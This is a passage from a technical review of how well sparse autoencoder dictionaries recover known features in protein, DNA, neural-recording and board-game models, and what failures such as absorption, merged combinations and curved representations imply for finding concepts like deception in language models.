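The matches are good for single residues. With recall counted by residue, one latent detects disulfide bonds, which join two cysteines, with an F1 of 0.79, and another detects the active sites of proteases with an F1 of 0.93. By the same measure, the two dictionaries matched 29.1% and 24.0% of the concepts in the test set. But the 0.8% baseline came from the neurons of a different model, ESM-2. Comparing the latents with Boltz-2's own neurons would show how much the dictionary contributes.

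The lack of labels is most serious for the small molecules. Migliorini and colleagues predicted Boltz-2's binding strengths from the latents, and 291 of the 16,384 were enough to account for about half the variation. Most of the ten most influential latents were active on the small molecule, where hardly any labels exist, so the reference list is of little help in interpreting them.

### DNA and recordings from the brain

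Migliorini and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders have also found interpretable latents in Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences. Evo 2 combines attention with convolutional layers, so it isn't a pure transformer. Biologists have mapped the genes of well-studied organisms in detail, but know much less about what many of the stretches between them do. A latent that activates in those stretches and matches no expert label is even harder to judge than an unlabelled latent in a protein model.

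For recordings of brain activity, a list of what the latents should represent can be exact but very short. *Beyond Black Boxes* describes a TopK autoencoder with 192 latents for POYO+, a transformer trained on recordings from the visual cortex of 256 mice. The mice watched striped patterns that drifted in one of eight directions and flickered at one of five rates, which gives 40 known combinations. POYO+ also learned from recordings made while mice watched photographs and films, but there is no comparable list for those.

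The researchers mapped how strongly each latent responded to the 40 combinations. The median latent covered about 40% of them, or 16, compared with 90% for the numbers in the original activations. The latents are more selective, but still far from one latent per combination. The researchers based these maps on the combination that POYO+ predicted, not the one the mouse had watched, and POYO+ identified the direction correctly only about 45% of the time. The maps therefore describe what the latents contribute to the model's answers and don't test whether the latents recover the known stimulus.

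Interventions gave clearer results. Switching off the latents for one direction made POYO+ worse mainly at recognising that direction, and this held across twelve separately trained autoencoders.

The researchers also looked for latents that distinguish types of neuron, which POYO+ had not learned to predict. A classifier on the latents identified recordings from one type, SST neurons, with an accuracy of 0.73. Switching off the latents associated with SST lowered this to 0.56 and did not significantly affect accuracy for a second type, VIP. Some latents contained information about both types, which the researchers say is why SST accuracy did not fall further. The intervention shows which latents contain information about cell types, but not whether POYO+ uses that information, because only the researchers' classifier had to identify the types.

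## Why dictionaries miss features, and what that implies for text

In Othello, chess and photographs of birds, linear probes detect many features that no single latent matches well. Suppose a probe detects "my disc on D3" almost perfectly, but the best latent has an F1 of only 0.5. The dictionary may have merged the feature with others, split it into parts, or used many latents to cover small parts of a curved structure. The model may also compute with variables other than the ones researchers chose to probe for, even though probes can detect those. Further tests could distinguish these explanations.

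### Combinations that cost less than their parts

Neighbouring Othello squares often have the same owner, because a move flips every trapped disc in a line. Suppose the model represents "mine on D3" and "mine on E3" as perpendicular unit vectors a and b, and each feature has strength 1 when present. In 100 positions, both features are present in 30, each is present alone in 10, and neither in 50.

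A dictionary with one latent per square rebuilds all of this perfectly. Its L1 penalty, before multiplying by λ, is

10 + 10 + 30 × 2 = 80

A dictionary with three latents ("D3 only", "E3 only" and "both") also rebuilds it perfectly. The direction for "both" is (a + b)/√2, so it needs a strength of √2 to produce a + b. The penalty is

10 + 10 + 30 × √2 = 62.4

The second dictionary has a 22% lower penalty, even though the model stores the two squares separately. If the penalty counts active latents, the gap is wider, with 80 for the first dictionary and 50 for the second. An ordinary ReLU encoder can compute the three latents. If d and e are the strengths of the two features, "D3 only" is ReLU(d − e) and "both" is √2 × ReLU(d + e − 1).

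D3 is mine in 40 positions. The latent for "both" is active in 30 of them and no others, so its F1 is 0.86, while "D3 only" has an F1 of 0.40. Together they are active in exactly the right 40 positions, so board reconstruction would be perfect. Combining discs into one latent reduces the sparsity penalty more for longer runs. Five discs in a row add 5 to the penalty as separate latents but only √5 ≈ 2.2 as one, which may be why an early Othello dictionary had a latent for five white discs in a column.

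TopK has no penalty, but if k is smaller than the number of features present, combining them has a similar advantage.

But a dictionary has limited room for combination latents. An Othello board has 2,016 pairs of squares. Each disc can be mine or yours, so there are 8,064 two-disc combinations, almost enough to fill a dictionary of 8,192 latents. Triples would need 333,312 latents. A dictionary can therefore hold only the most useful combinations, and which ones are most useful depends on the games.

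A researcher could test this explanation by training a second dictionary on positions where the two discs seldom occur together, then running it on positions where they do. If the model stores the squares separately, the new latent for D3 should still switch on. If the model stores the pair in its own direction, the latent should fail to switch on and the reconstruction should get worse.

### Features that always occur together

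If two features always occur together, the activation contains only the sum of their directions, and the data can't determine how to divide it. The main recovery theorem in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) therefore requires that each feature sometimes occur without the other.

If two features always occur together in the data, merging them into one latent doesn't lower a dictionary's score. The merged latent would have a perfect F1 for both features on similar data, and a probe couldn't separate them either, because their labels would be identical. The mistake shows only on inputs where one feature appears without the other. For example, when White castles kingside, the king lands on g1 and the rook on f1. If a latent for the rook on f1 also switches on when the king has moved to g1 without castling and there is no rook on f1, it has merged the two.

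Features that usually occur together can merge too, at least in small dictionaries. Peng and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on two text embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. In a dictionary with 4,096 latents, one latent responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The largest dictionary had separate latents for the three meanings. This is evidence that a larger dictionary helps. But the researchers used the largest dictionary as their stand-in for the true features, so they couldn't detect features that it had merged.

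Researchers disagree about whether the activations determine a correct dictionary. Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, argue that they don't. The training loss rewards sparse reconstruction at one layer but doesn't measure how the next layer uses the result, so they expect different runs to give different latents however well researchers tune them. They propose instead a matrix that predicts a set of quantities at one layer from the same quantities at the layer before. Its eigenvalues don't depend on the choice of coordinates, and the estimates converged with more data on GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B. But the eigenvalues don't identify concepts, and on the task with Mary and John, the corresponding directions predicted the effects of removing parts of the model's activity less well than principal components, the directions in which activations vary most.

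Peng and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They assume that every activation is a sparse sum of fixed directions and that all combinations of features occur. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other dictionary can describe every input exactly with fewer active latents than the dictionary of those directions, and that a smaller one would sometimes need at least twice as many. In their experiments, about 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger dictionary.

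The disagreement is mostly about whether real models meet these assumptions. The reference lists for board games don't, because many combinations of listed features are impossible. For example, a knight and a bishop can never both stand on f3. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee a unique dictionary for chess, though it doesn't rule one out.

### Splitting and absorption

Sometimes one feature implies another, as "pinned knight" implies "pinned piece". *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) tested this using an autoencoder with four latents and an L1 penalty, trained on four artificial features. A broad feature was present 25% of the time and each of the other three 5%. When the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When one of the narrow features occurred only with the broad one, the broad feature's latent switched off whenever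 that narrow feature was present.

The reason is an identity. Let z₀ and z₁ be the strengths of the broad and narrow features, with directions a₀ and a₁:

z₀a₀ + z₁a₁ = (z₀ − z₁)a₀ + z₁(a₀ + a₁)

In the experiment, both strengths are 1 when the features are present, so the first term on the right disappears. One latent with the direction a₀ + a₁ can then represent both features when they occur together. Unlike the combination of D3 and E3, this needs no extra latent, because the narrow feature never occurs alone. The broad latent now fires on only 20 of every 25 cases, so its recall is 0.8 and its F1 is 0.89. Its recall falls further if the latents for more narrow features fire in its place.

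The same thing happened with real words. In a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, a latent for words starting with S had an F1 of 0.81 but stayed off for "short", which had its own latent. The direction of the "short" latent had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with a probe for the letter S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. Switching it off had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. When the researchers removed the part of its direction that pointed along the probe, the effect disappeared.

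To test for absorption, researchers take the inputs that the probe gets right and the main latents miss, then switch off the other active latents one at a time. If one of them has a much larger effect than the rest and points partly in the probe's direction, it has absorbed the feature. Chanin and colleagues think this test underestimates absorption, because it ignores cases where several latents absorb the feature together or the main latent is weakened but still active. The test also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, where attention has already moved the information about the letter to another token. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues use a variant that compares the main latents' contribution along the probe's direction with the original activation's component in that direction.

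Ordinary splitting is easier to detect than absorption. Researchers train a probe on the best latent, then on the best two, and so on. In one Gemma dictionary, adding a second latent clearly improved detection of words starting with L, because one latent covered uppercase L and the other lowercase l. With absorption, a few extra latents won't help much, because the missing cases may be spread over hundreds of latents that each respond to a single word.

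Larger dictionaries might solve the problem or make it worse. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in Gemma dictionaries with 65,000 latents than in those with 16,000. Peng and colleagues found that a broad latent can disappear and then come back as dictionaries grow. The table shows the recall of their best latent for the prefix "a" on three kinds of input.

| Latents in the dictionary | Starts with "ab" | Starts with "ap" | Starts with "as" |
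|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

In their explanation, a dictionary with room for one latent learns "pet". With room for two, it learns "dog" and "cat", each with some "pet" mixed in, and no latent covers all pets. With room for three, it can learn all three. However, the largest dictionary had 128 active latents per text, compared with 32 in the smallest ones. When the researchers gave the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest, the dip disappeared. The splitting may therefore have been caused by too few active latents rather than too few latents in total.

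This may also explain part of the conflict with Chanin and colleagues. An L1 penalty always rewards using fewer latents, even in a dictionary of the right size. TopK rewards it only if k is too small. The proof by Peng and colleagues also allows a narrow feature to be stronger than the broad one. That would make z₀ − z₁ negative, and a latent can't have a negative strength. In Chanin and colleagues' artificial data, the two strengths were always equal. Board features may be closer to that case, since a disc is either there or not, but nobody seems to have tested for absorption in Othello with this method.

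### Curves and regions

A dictionary gives each latent one direction, but a model may represent a concept in another way. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) works out what each autoencoder design assumes about concepts. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates the concept from everything else. TopK latents compete with each other, which makes the regions where they are active more flexible, but TopK assumes that concepts differ by angle and that all need the same number of latents.

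The researchers tested this on artificial clusters of points. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had an F1 of 1 for a cluster that a flat boundary could separate from the others, but at most about 0.5 for a cluster that no flat boundary could separate. In another test, with five concepts that occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions, TopK explained 80% of a concept's variance only when k exceeded the concept's number of dimensions. A new design, SpaDE, whose latents respond to distance from a learned point, reached an F1 of 1 for both clusters in the first test. It also had the best single latents for parts of speech in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, and for ten classes of photographs in DINOv2. However, the researchers built SpaDE for exactly these conditions and tested only concepts that exclude each other.

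If a linear probe detects a feature but a ReLU latent doesn't, the shape of the feature's boundary can't be the reason, because the probe has already found a flat one. Boundary shape could explain why latents miss features that only non-linear probes detect, such as whether an Othello disc is black or white.

Curves better explain features that linear probes can read. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B arranges days of the week, years, ages, temperatures and colours along smooth curves or surfaces. Moving an activation gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the arrangement affects its behaviour.

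A dictionary could represent such a curve with a few latents that are all active along its whole length, or with many latents that each cover one stretch. The researchers trained dictionaries of five designs and found a mixture of the two. The latents overlapped, and reconstructing a curve took many more of them than the curve had dimensions. For the curve representing calendar years, most dictionaries had some latents for the last digit, which activated every ten years, and others for the decade.

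Such latents could make the target of a "1987" probe look like a feature that the dictionary missed. Suppose one latent activates on every year ending in 7 and another on every year in the 1980s, and all years of the century are equally common. Each identifies 1987 with a precision of 0.1, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.18, but only 1987 activates both. Board reconstruction would also miss this combination, because it joins latents with "or" instead of "and".

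Bhalla and colleagues looked for such groups without labels by checking which latents tend to be active together or apart, after adjusting for how often each is active and for indirect links through other latents. This separated the latents for colours, days and temperatures, which comparing the latents' directions failed to do. It also found a group that tracks uncertainty in scientific measurements, which nobody had been looking for. The comparison used only three latents per concept, and the researchers call the method an unreliable workaround.

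A curve doesn't prove that the model lacks separate directions. Peng and colleagues argue that ordinary features can produce a curve if neighbouring features tend to be active together, and they rebuilt the curves for dates and colours from small sets of latents.

### Does the model use the listed features?

An early count found Othello latents for only 9 of 180 board features. Another researcher objected that people who study a model don't get to choose which variables it computes with. The critic saw little reason to expect latents to classify the board as probes do, except for "this square is a legal move". Even if the model did store a feature A, a sparsity penalty could produce latents for "A and B" and "A without B" instead of one for A. The critic therefore predicted that combinations of latents would classify the board well.

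The person who did the count agreed that researchers can't choose the ontology, but thought this was part of what made the result interesting. A model might hold one ontology that people understand and another alien to them. A dictionary could then contain many interpretable latents and still miss the ontology that people understand. In a far more capable system, researchers could overlook what they most wanted to find as a result.

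The two positions are partly compatible, because the critic was asking how the model works and the author whether the dictionary finds what people need. Evidence could still favour one over the other:

- For the critic: editing combination latents changes the model's moves in ways that editing single squares can't reproduce, or the latents' variables predict the moves better than the board does.
- For the author: editing single squares changes the moves as the rules predict, but no latent or small group of latents can make the same edit.

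Some of this evidence exists. When Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg used a probe's direction to change the owner of one disc, the model's predictions closely followed the altered board. This supports the author, because the model evidently uses a board that people understand. As the critic predicted, Karvonen and colleagues later got a board reconstruction score of 0.95 from groups of latents, but a coverage score of only 0.52 from single ones.

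However, board reconstruction uses labels to decide which latents belong to which square. Someone without those labels would have thousands of latents and not know how to combine them. The author's worry therefore remains when nobody has the labels, which is the case that matters most for language models. Grouping latents by when they are active might help, but nobody has shown that it can rebuild a board.

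The choice of layer also matters. Researchers in the same discussion reported that the Othello model mostly uses its board representation in the middle layers, although probes are more accurate in later layers. If so, the layer with the most accurate probe may be one where the representation no longer has much effect on the model's moves. Editing the same square of the represented board at each layer would show where the model uses it, and therefore where a missing latent is a real failure.

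### From failures in games to failures in text

A pessimist would infer that because dictionaries miss features in game models, they will also miss features in language models. This argument first assumes that the method is the same in both settings, which is correct. Researchers use the same losses and designs for both, and Othello-GPT has the architecture of a language model.

There is direct evidence for the second premise, that the causes of failure also exist in text. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds for Gemma-2-2B and smaller sets for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. No Gemma latent matched the probes for first letters, just as no dictionary matched the probes in chess. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how a latent for punctuation can split into latents for commas, full stops and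 question marks, with none left for punctuation in general.

Combination latents occur in text as well. In work that Chanin and colleagues cite, Bussmann and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first one's latents. It broke the latent for "Einstein" down into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Bhalla and colleagues also found their curves in a language model. The evidence for these failures in text therefore doesn't depend on the analogy with games.

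Missed features may be less common in text than in Othello. On average, more than 30 Othello squares are occupied, so more than 30 of the 128 listed features are present at once. Sparse methods aren't designed for features that are present this often, and most concepts in text are much rarer. Chess is somewhat closer to text, with at most 32 of 768 piece features present, but the best coverage in chess was no higher than in Othello.

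According to the theory of Peng and colleagues, dictionaries find the most common features first, so they may miss rare ones. Three of the four designs followed this order on artificial data. Text also has deep hierarchies, from "food" to "potatoes" to "hash browns", and absorption can occur at each level. We therefore can't use the coverage of about 0.5 in board games to estimate coverage in a language model, which could be higher or lower.

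Scale is the least certain difference. If Peng and colleagues are right, larger dictionaries with enough active latents will recover both broad and narrow features. In their tests on prefixes, cities and species, average F1 was highest with 65,000 or 131,000 latents. But they studied embeddings of whole texts and name studying the residual stream as a next step. The Othello dictionaries already had 64 latents for each feature on the list, so a shortage of latents can't easily explain their low coverage.

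### From successes in games to successes in text

It takes more premises, most of them weaker, to make the optimistic inference that dictionaries will recover the concepts in a language model because they recover the board in a game model.

- The model must represent the concept. A model can't predict legal Othello moves reliably without keeping track of the discs in some way, and probes confirm that it does. Predicting text doesn't obviously require a single variable for deception.
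- The concept must be common enough. Board features in Othello are common. If the frequency of features in text falls with their rank i as i^−1.5, the theorem of Peng and colleagues guarantees only about 26% more recovered features each time the dictionary doubles in size. Their simulations recovered many more than the theorem guarantees, so the bound is probably too pessimistic.
- Someone must be able to identify the right latents. The 0.95 in Othello depended on exact labels, which deception doesn't have.
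- The result must carry over to other models. Even two maze models with nearly the same skill stored connections in different ways.
- The result must hold at a larger size. The board-game models are small and have a closed world to describe. Nobody knows how many features a commercial language model represents.

Success in games shows that the method can find things a model has computed, as well as things visible in its input. There is also some direct evidence that it works on text. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries on different collections of text, and 26–59% of the directions matched between them, compared with at most 15% for principal components. The latents are therefore not just accidents of the training data, although a stable latent can still miss many cases of the concept it seems to represent.

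A single good counterexample refutes the claim that a dictionary has a latent for every concept a model represents, and Othello and first letters each provide one. But even many successes on board squares can't establish that claim for text.

Failing to find a latent for deception is therefore weak evidence that a language model doesn't represent deception. Even if the dictionary has such a latent, it may miss some cases. For example, if another latent represents fraudulent emails, the general deception latent might be off for those emails. A researcher can look for such gaps by training a probe on labelled examples and reading the cases that the probe detects but the latent misses.
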